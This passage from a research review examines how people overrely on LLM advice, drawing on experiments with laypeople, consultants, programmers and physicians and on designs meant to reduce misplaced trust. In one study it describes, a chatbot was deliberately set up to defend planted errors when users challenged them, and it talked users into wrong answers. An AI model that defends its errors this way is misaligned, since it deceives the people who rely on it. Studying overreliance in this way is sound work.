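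The rise from 39% to 52% probably overstates how much the questions increased overreliance. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose between the possible preferences at random, so some people asked for changes because the recommendation did not suit them. Such requests fell from 19% of all responses to 11% when the assistant asked questions first. The last two rows of the table measure more directly how people handled the mistake. Both point to less scrutiny after questions, but neither difference was statistically significant.

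A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence. Each decision had three parts, and the assistant asked about only two. When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of flawed responses and named the mistake in 23% of cases. When it was in the remaining part, they accepted 43% and named the mistake in 37%.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it with the assistant, or they may see their own preference in the response and conclude that the rest is right too. In the lock example, the response matched the user's wish to install it without help but missed the deadline. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the assistant always used the preferences it had asked for.

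The questions did not significantly affect ratings of trust in the assistant, but people who had answered them reported less need to double-check its recommendations (5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7).

### Highlighting doubtful figures

If people fail to check because nothing looks wrong, a system could point out what is likely to be wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, in which 120 people compared three pairs of SUVs using GPT-3, an older model that provided the probability it assigned to each piece of text. One group saw measurements highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less, another also saw more probable measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text.

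On the pair where GPT-3 tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. Each group had about 40 people, so these gains have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, but both were statistically significant. Highlighting made no clear difference on the easy pairs, where people did well in every group.

The highlighting worked by getting people to search again. Among those who began by asking for a full comparison of the two vehicles, the numbers who made a meaningful follow-up search were:

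| | Easy pair | Pair with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 across both pairs | (same people) |
| Either kind of highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People with highlighting therefore checked more often when the answer was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. But about half of them made no meaningful follow-up search on the pair with errors.

The researchers had also made the check unusually likely to succeed. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the last pair, so its errors tended to appear in red, and anyone who searched again was likely to get the right figures. The experiment shows that people can use a good warning when they have an easy way to act on it, but not how often a real system's warnings would be good or whether asking again would correct the mistake.

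### Asking the same chatbot again

Asking a chatbot again does not always help. Liu and colleagues instructed theirs to defend its planted errors if anyone challenged them. In the quiz about survival equipment, nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time on the task page, then went to the chatbot and typed and edited further questions. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant wrote that they had explained the disagreement to the chatbot and "it convinced me".

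These people noticed a reason for doubt and tried to resolve it, but they did so by asking the chatbot that had made the error. Their experience differs from that of the people choosing SUVs mainly because the second answer was also wrong. Chatbots sometimes correct themselves when a user objects, so Liu and colleagues' chatbot, which was designed to repeat its errors, is harder to check than many real ones. But a user who gets the same answer twice cannot tell whether the chatbot is right or has repeated its mistake.

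Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a failure to act on doubt. The time limit may also have contributed, because participants had 15 minutes for each task, and looking for an independent source takes longer than typing another question. The pattern is a correlation in a small group, so it does not show that asking the chatbot caused people to overrely on it.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can avoid an error by declining to answer. Most experiments on overreliance do not measure this, because they require participants to choose one of the options. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline.

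Everyone answered the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Some people worked alone, and others had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model made by StepFun. The researchers chose the questions because the model almost always got them wrong.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could ask for the AI's answer. Across all five experiments, people without AI declined between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment and whether money was at stake, while people with AI declined at most 8% of the time. When no money was at stake, access to AI also cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

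Guessing cost nothing in those conditions, so people had little reason to decline even if they were unsure. Other conditions provide a better test, because people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right:

expected gain from answering = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

Answering pays on average only if *p* is above one half. Marcoccia and colleagues reminded the 843 participants in their experiment of these payments at every question. The share of wrong answers in the table is calculated by subtracting the other two shares from the total.

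| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, people gave 47 more wrong answers per 100 questions with access to the AI than without it. They declined 30 fewer questions and gave 17 fewer right answers. Most of the research counts only lost right answers, so it would miss almost two thirds of the increase in wrong ones.

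Money reduced the loss of right answers from 17 to 11 per 100 questions, but the effect on how often people declined to answer stayed about as large as before. At these rates, people with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. People also followed most of the wrong answers they saw when Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback.

People asked for the AI's answer less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and money still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Some people must therefore have rejected advice they were shown. The researchers did not record whether these people had looked up the answer elsewhere.

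#### Whether people became less cautious or more confident

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their own confidence data point to a simpler possibility. In the one experiment that measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were:

| | Confidence without AI | Right without AI | Confidence with AI | Right with AI |
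|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 29.6 | 28% | 75.9 | 10% |
| Money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | 73.5 | 17% |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, it was far too high. (The abstract describes confidence as having nearly doubled, which fits the figures with money at stake. With no money at stake, it was about two and a half times as high.)

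Under a payment rule that rewards answering when confidence is above 50%, people who are 73.5% sure of an answer should give it. Participants may therefore have kept the same threshold for answering but become too sure that the AI was right. If AI makes people less careful about when to answer, a prominent "I don't know" button might help, but if it makes them overconfident, they would see no reason to press it. Comparing how often people decline at the same level of confidence, with and without AI, would help separate the two explanations.

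The researchers also argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants had no indication that the model did badly on these questions. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to accept its answer, even if that expectation is wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other five.

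The experiments therefore show how people respond when a model is wrong on almost every question. They cannot show how often access to AI leads people into error in general, or whether a mostly accurate model would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much. If it did, many of the extra answers would be right, and the loss of "I don't know" would be less of a problem.

The rate of declining without AI is also uncertain. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so some people may have been skipping questions to finish sooner. With AI, they could finish almost as quickly by copying its answer. In the experiment that asked for confidence after each question, people with neither AI nor money at stake declined only 17% of the time, perhaps because the confidence question encouraged them to guess. But people declined less often with AI in every experiment, including that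 one.

### Why cutting overreliance can raise underreliance

Designers can reduce overreliance by making people more reluctant to follow all advice, but this also makes them reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three designs for both effects in two-step trials with advice from GPT-4o. When the advice differed from the first answer, there were four possible outcomes:

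| | Following the advice would improve the answer | Following the advice would not improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | Appropriate reliance on the AI | Overreliance |
| Kept their own answer | Underreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and used photographs to estimate how many beans were in two glass jars. Participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers controlled how often the advice was good.

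One group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it, so on the jar task they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

| Design | LSAT: overreliance | LSAT: underreliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance |
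|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

The overreliance columns show how often people followed advice that would not improve their answer, and the underreliance columns show how often they rejected advice that would have improved it. On the LSAT, replacing one wrong answer with another therefore counts as overreliance. For the jars, almost any movement towards the advice counts as following it, which is why those overreliance rates are so high.

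The trade-off was clearest when the answer was left unstated. On the jar task, this reduced overreliance by 28 points but raised underreliance by 24, and both changes were statistically significant. Some people may have rejected good advice because they did not want to do the arithmetic, not because they doubted the advice. On the LSAT, highlighting and unstated answers both significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance rose by 14 points with highlighting and 8 points with unstated answers, but those increases could be due to chance.

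Final accuracy did not differ significantly between ordinary advice and any of the three designs. On the LSAT, people got 36.0% of the questions right before seeing advice and 46.1% afterwards. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or GPT-4o had it.

#### When the trade-off is worthwhile

Whether a design helps depends on how often the advice is better than the person's own answer. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which it is:

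net reduction in wrong decisions = (1 − q) × fall in overreliance − q × rise in underreliance

According to the LSAT estimates, if the advice were better in 80 of 100 disagreements, highlighting words would prevent about four cases of overreliance among the other 20 but add about 11 cases of underreliance among the 80. Highlighting would prevent more cases than it added only if the advice were better in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. For unstated answers, the threshold is about 70% on the LSAT and 54% on the jar task.

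These thresholds are rough because they are based on uncertain estimates treated as exact, and on the assumption that people would respond the same way to a more accurate model. They also give equal weight to both kinds of wrong decision. As models improve, a design that makes people warier of all advice becomes harder to justify, unless the remaining errors are especially harmful.

#### The reminder to verify

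On the LSAT, the reminder was the only design that appeared to reduce both problems. It significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate at which people followed helpful advice divided by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. It did not significantly improve that measure on the jar task.

The result on the LSAT needs replication. Its p-value was .04, and the researchers made 36 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so a few such results could easily arise by chance. The reminder was also identical on good and bad advice, so it couldn't show people which advice to reject and could have helped only by making them read more carefully. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment had read a warning too, and many still followed a chatbot that had repeatedly misled them. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears every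 time.

#### Doubt that people can resolve

Highlighting more than doubled the share of right choices between SUVs, but did not significantly improve accuracy on the LSAT. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the cause is uncertain. One likely reason is that people choosing SUVs could search again, and the researchers had ensured that a second search usually gave correct figures. In the LSAT experiment, Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so those who became doubtful could only think harder about a difficult question or fall back on a first answer that was usually wrong.

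The highlighting may also have been less informative. An LLM can assign a low probability to a word because the sentence could be phrased in other ways, even when all the likely phrasings state the same facts. A highlighted measurement of an SUV is easier to interpret, because the uncertainty is about the number itself.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, similarly separates features that make an answer easier to verify from those that make it look more authoritative. It also notes that adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

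### Intervening only when someone seems to overrely

A system could watch for signs that a particular user has stopped checking, instead of slowing everyone down. Liu and colleagues looked for such signs in participants' activity logs. While planning a trip, people who overrelied heavily often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the survival quiz, some people who overrelied heavily went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the chatbot's answer once and ranked the items on their own.

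The researchers propose that the system adapt to how each person uses the chatbot. If someone keeps pasting text, the system could highlight the names and numbers in it and look for supporting evidence. If someone asks the chatbot nearly the same question several times, the system could suggest another source. Suggesting another source would address the failure of the people who took their doubts back to the chatbot.

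Liu and colleagues have not tested these interventions, and they write that 77 people are too few to build a model that predicts overreliance. The same behaviour can also have different causes. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph may be careless, short of time or already sure that it is correct. The chatbot in the experiment always contained planted errors, so we cannot tell from the records whether people who use a reliable chatbot well behave in the same way. If they do, a system that intervened whenever it detected such behaviour would often interrupt people who were right to accept the answer.

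## Consultants, programmers and doctors given wrong advice

Most experiments on overreliance use laypeople, who often know little about the questions and have little at stake. Experiments with consultants, programmers and doctors show that many professionals accept wrong advice too, even though they have training and their pay or reputation may depend on the result. Doctors also reject a good deal of correct advice, and in at least one experiment they lost more right answers this way than through overreliance.

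### Consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants had up to four years of work experience on average. The experiment took place in 2023 and used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April that year.

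About half of the consultants, 373 people, had to advise the chief executive of a fictitious company on which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers and BCG had adjusted the task so that GPT-4's own first answer would be wrong.

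All participants first solved a similar problem without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

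About 65% of consultants in the two GPT-4 groups chose the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI. BCG's own account of the experiment reports a 23% fall, which is the same 19 points as a share of the 84.5% who chose correctly without AI. Because the comparison group worked on the same problem without AI, the 19-point difference directly measures the harm.

The consultants had incentives to try hard. An honest effort earned recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that recognition, and the company named the top 20% to their managers. Many still accepted GPT-4's answer, and some later told BCG they had found its reasoning very convincing. The experiment cannot show how much the incentives helped, because every group had them.

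#### Training and warnings

The training taught consultants how to use GPT-4 and let them practise on the problem they had just solved. It also showed them an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned them against relying heavily on it for this kind of task. The trained consultants did 10.6 points worse than those who used GPT-4 without training.

BCG suggests the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. Alternatively, half an hour of learning to use GPT-4 may have influenced them more than the warning that came with it. The trained group finished about five minutes sooner than the untrained GPT-4 users, which fits either explanation.

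The difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without training could also be due to chance (p = .08). The margin of error includes effects ranging from an improvement of about 1 point with training to a decline of about 22 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such training does harm, but fairly good evidence that it does not help much on a problem like this one.

#### Wrong recommendations that read well

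Business school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. They rated recommendations written with GPT-4 higher, including the wrong ones. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged about 5.3 out of 10 and right ones about 6.0. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 added 1.4 to 1.8 points to wrong recommendations, which would put them above the average for right recommendations written without AI.

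These estimates are rough, since only 20 people in the group without AI gave a wrong answer. But they suggest a problem for organisations that rely on managers to catch mistakes. A manager who judges a junior colleague's work by how well it is argued may rate a wrong recommendation written with AI above a right one written without it.

#### The task that suited GPT-4

The other 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. GPT-4 greatly improved their performance on this task. Graders gave work done without AI an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for work done with GPT-4 and 5.86 when the consultants had also received training. The GPT-4 users completed about 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the earlier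 task without AI gained the most.

People with training did slightly better on tasks GPT-4 did well and worse on tasks it did badly, as one would expect if training mainly led them to use GPT-4's output more.

The 19-point loss comes from the AI's error on one problem, so it doesn't show how consultants do with AI in general. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a later experiment on the overall effect, with consultants, data analysts and managers who could double their pay by submitting high-quality work. AI raised the average grade by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, or 18%. The gain was 0.82 points on ordinary tasks. On "agentic" tasks (broadly, those that need a series of steps with tools), it was 0.27 points and could easily have been due to chance. As the BCG experiment shows, people can benefit from AI on average and still seriously over-rely on it for particular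 tasks.

### Programmers

A programmer who accepts a flawed suggestion may not find out for months, because insecure code usually runs normally until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people complete security-related programming tasks with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002. People with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

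Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C* (2022), found a smaller effect with another early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), participants who wrote C code with the assistant's suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than a control group without it. In both experiments the flaws came from the models themselves, and most participants were students rather than working programmers.

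The two results are compatible. Perry and colleagues found that security was significantly worse over five tasks in three programming languages, while Sandoval and colleagues measured how many more bugs people wrote in C. The tasks may also explain part of the difference, since a suggestion that merely works is more likely to contain a serious flaw when the task is about security.

Both experiments measured the finished code, so their results show the net effect of all the assistant's suggestions, good and bad, but not how often programmers accepted insecure ones. A programmer may have accepted one flaw from the assistant and avoided another because the assistant's code was safer than what they would have written.

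The finding about people's beliefs may matter more than the number of bugs, because programmers who think their code is secure have little reason to test it or ask a colleague to review it. Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident than their results justified when they had a chatbot.

A 2023 replication cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. In a survey by the security company Snyk, 56.4% of software professionals said insecure suggestions were common. None of these figures describes the coding tools of 2026, which write much larger pieces of code at a time. These tools may make fewer mistakes per line, but programmers may also read less of the code. The experiments from 2022 cannot show which of these effects matters more.

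### Doctors given planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training on AI protects doctors from following wrong LLM advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

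The physicians could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources, but did not have to. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

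| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases without errors, the average loss on the other three was twice as large, about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the top diagnosis.

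However, the comparison group received correct advice, so the trial does not show how much worse the physicians did than they would have without AI. Some would have misdiagnosed the cases with flawed advice anyway, and were harmed only in that they did not get correct advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, too, wrong advice looked far more harmful when compared with correct advice than with no AI.

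The trial also cannot show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. After 20 hours of instruction, including some in critical evaluation, these physicians were still susceptible to errors in LLM advice that they were free to ignore.

#### Telling doctors which advice to doubt

A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. As in the earlier study, they diagnosed six cases with optional advice, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs of different families.

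Physicians who saw these traffic-light cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues could show people which recommendations to doubt, whereas the reminders that Bo and colleagues tested were the same for good and bad advice.

The physicians saw all the cues together, so the trial does not show which ones worked. No group received error-free advice, so the trial also does not show how much of the harm remained. The ratings may work less well on real mistakes, because a panel of other LLMs can probably spot an error that researchers inserted into one model's answer more easily than an error that all the models would make.

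### Doctors and a model's own errors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did not alter the model's errors. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Some worked alone, and others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

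| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed wrong diagnosis, explanation correct | Followed wrong diagnosis, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | no such cases | 30.4% |

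Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. This gain does not seem to have come from catching more errors, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with little or no explanation (25.0% and 30.6%). Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify errors.

Part of the improvement probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. It is uncertain whether the step-by-step format itself also helped. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another found no significant benefit, but it included only cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, which left out the cases where the format made the most difference.

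The ranked list had a clearer drawback, because radiologists adopted its first diagnosis in most of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. The list may have made GPT-4's first choice look like the result of a careful comparison, even though listing alternatives resembles how doctors normally reason and is supposed to keep them from settling on one idea too soon. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

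#### When a citation seems to support the error

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested advice that came with sources. Their system, CORA, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answered with links to what it had found. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, which anyone can download. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries, all but three past their residency, each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

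The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. Chanda and colleagues measured how the physicians responded to advice with two ratios introduced by Schemmer and colleagues. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when only CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when only they were right. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, laypeople judging hotel reviews adopted correct advice much less often and resisted wrong advice slightly more often.

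The averages conceal a large difference that depended on what the physicians thought of the sources.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept own correct answer against CORA's wrong one | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Looking for support in the sources was a sensible strategy. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated it found a supporting source, and on 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer about two thirds of the time.

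The researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive, so the table does not prove that the sources changed people's minds. A physician who was already starting to accept CORA's answer may have rated its source as more supportive, despite instructions to judge support separately from correctness. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. They still raise a concern about links as a remedy for overreliance, even though links reduced it in the Theta experiment. CORA's users had to judge every source, and checking did not protect them when the source was misleading.

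#### Doctors who caught most of the errors

Other trials are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical LLM, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists identified most of the fabrications and made fewer errors overall than without the system. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about them. Liu and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, had instructions to defend its errors.

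In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases twice on the same day, before and after seeing LLM output. None of the 1,680 pairs of answers went from right to wrong, and 26% were wrong both times. The physicians were all of intermediate or senior rank and could not look anything up between the two rounds. They may also have had few correct first answers to change, since the diseases were rare.

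These results probably differ from those of Qazi and colleagues more because of the errors than because of the doctors. Qazi and colleagues put a subtle error in half of the cases. Errors that a model makes on its own may be obvious, trivial or confined to cases that the doctor could not have solved anyway.

### Doctors who did not use correct advice

The best-known trial of doctors and LLMs found little effect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians each had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians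 without it.

The physicians would have done much better if they had adopted all of GPT-4's answers, but this is not necessarily a case of underreliance, because they could not have rejected advice they never saw. They wrote their own prompts, and some researchers proposed that they lacked the skill to get good answers out of GPT-4.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring, but gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and comment on where the two disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis first. Others gave their own answers first, using conventional resources, and could then revise them.

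Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored about 90%. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the system's design, because the AI alone scored similarly in both trials. Clinicians used correct advice when it was presented clearly, which suggests that part of the problem in the earlier trial was getting the advice rather than trusting it. However, the trials may have differed in other ways, and the clinicians in 2026 may have been more used to AI.

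When clinicians revised their answers after getting the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. A doctor who gives a chatbot their own diagnosis before asking for its opinion may therefore be hearing their own view repeated, and should not treat agreement as confirmation.

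#### Which failure costs more

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians kept a wrong answer despite CORA's correct advice 61 times (underreliance) and gave up a right answer after incorrect advice 17 times (overreliance). Underreliance was more than three times as common mainly because CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, which gave physicians many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

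The physicians' final accuracy was 82.6%. They would have scored higher by copying CORA every time, and would have reached 94% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it.

With a less accurate AI, the balance would shift. If *a* is the share of CORA's answers that are right, the physicians' rates imply:

right answers gained = share wrong at first × *a* × share who adopt correct advice = 0.292 × *a* × 0.643

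right answers lost = share right at first × (1 − *a*) × share who give in to wrong advice = 0.708 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57, so such advice would help physicians like these if it were right on more than about 57% of questions. The calculation assumes that physicians would treat a less accurate system the same way, and that CORA is no more likely to be wrong on questions the physician also gets wrong. It also counts every error equally, although replacing a correct diagnosis with a dangerous one may be much worse than leaving a physician's own mistake uncorrected.

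*AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians using LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone, but the size of the benefit varied between models, study designs and types of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial. It also describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

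### How much expertise protects

The clearest comparison by experience level comes from an experiment with a simulated AI, not an LLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

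| Experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The study compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, rather than with accuracy without any suggestion, so the gaps overstate the harm. Right suggestions may have helped the least experienced radiologists most, which would widen their gap even if all the radiologists were equally likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The three groups were also small, and the system gave only a rating, without the text that an LLM would add.

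The comparisons in the LLM experiments are weaker. At BCG, consultants overall did 23% worse on the second problem with GPT-4, and those who had done best on the first problem without AI did 17% worse. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to clinicians' scores. The orthopaedic trial found no significant difference between ranks in how much LLM output helped, but it was too small to rule one out.

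Experience has a more consistent effect on how much people gain from good advice. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, trainees reading brain scans went from 48.0% to 58.8% correct after seeing an LLM's suggestions. With those suggestions, their top three diagnoses included the correct one 81.1% of the time, about the same as for board-certified radiologists working alone (80.7%). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that junior doctors gained from LLM output on rare blood diseases, while specialists did not. The gains disappeared when the LLM's answer was biased. Showing doctors its reasoning did not restore the gains, although the doctors rated the biased answers lower.

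Experts can resist wrong advice better than novices and still lose as many right answers, because they start with more. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on all 100 questions in a test. A novice who would have got 50 right alone gives up 60% of those answers, and an expert who would have got 85 right gives up 35%. Each loses about 30 right answers, which leaves the expert with 55 and the novice with 20.

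Professionals and laypeople have rarely done the same task, but some experiments with a no-AI group allow a rough comparison. Wrong advice lowered the BCG consultants' accuracy by 14 points without training and 24.5 points with it. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 14 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, and by 32 points on the medical questions that Kim and colleagues used in 2023. The consultants' losses fall within the laypeople's range, but the tasks differ too much to show that expertise made no difference.

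According to Digital Health Insights, Viñas and colleagues found that doctors were no better than the laypeople in the team's earlier study at noticing an AI's classification errors. The doctors missed the errors even when they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes the opposite tendency to distrust algorithmic advice, which is strongest among highly trained experts. A doctor may show both tendencies, rejecting a correct recommendation that conflicts with their judgement and accepting a wrong one that looks plausible.

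*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of LLM support have used written cases or structured tasks. In most of these studies, a wrong answer could not harm a patient, so doctors may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they usually had only a few cases and ample time, while a busy clinic has more distractions and less opportunity to check answers.

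## What is known about executives, officials and political leaders

People whose decisions bind a large organisation or a state are hard to recruit for experiments. A few studies come close to testing how such leaders take advice from an LLM, but each differs from that case in its participants, task or measures.

### Executives forecasting a share price

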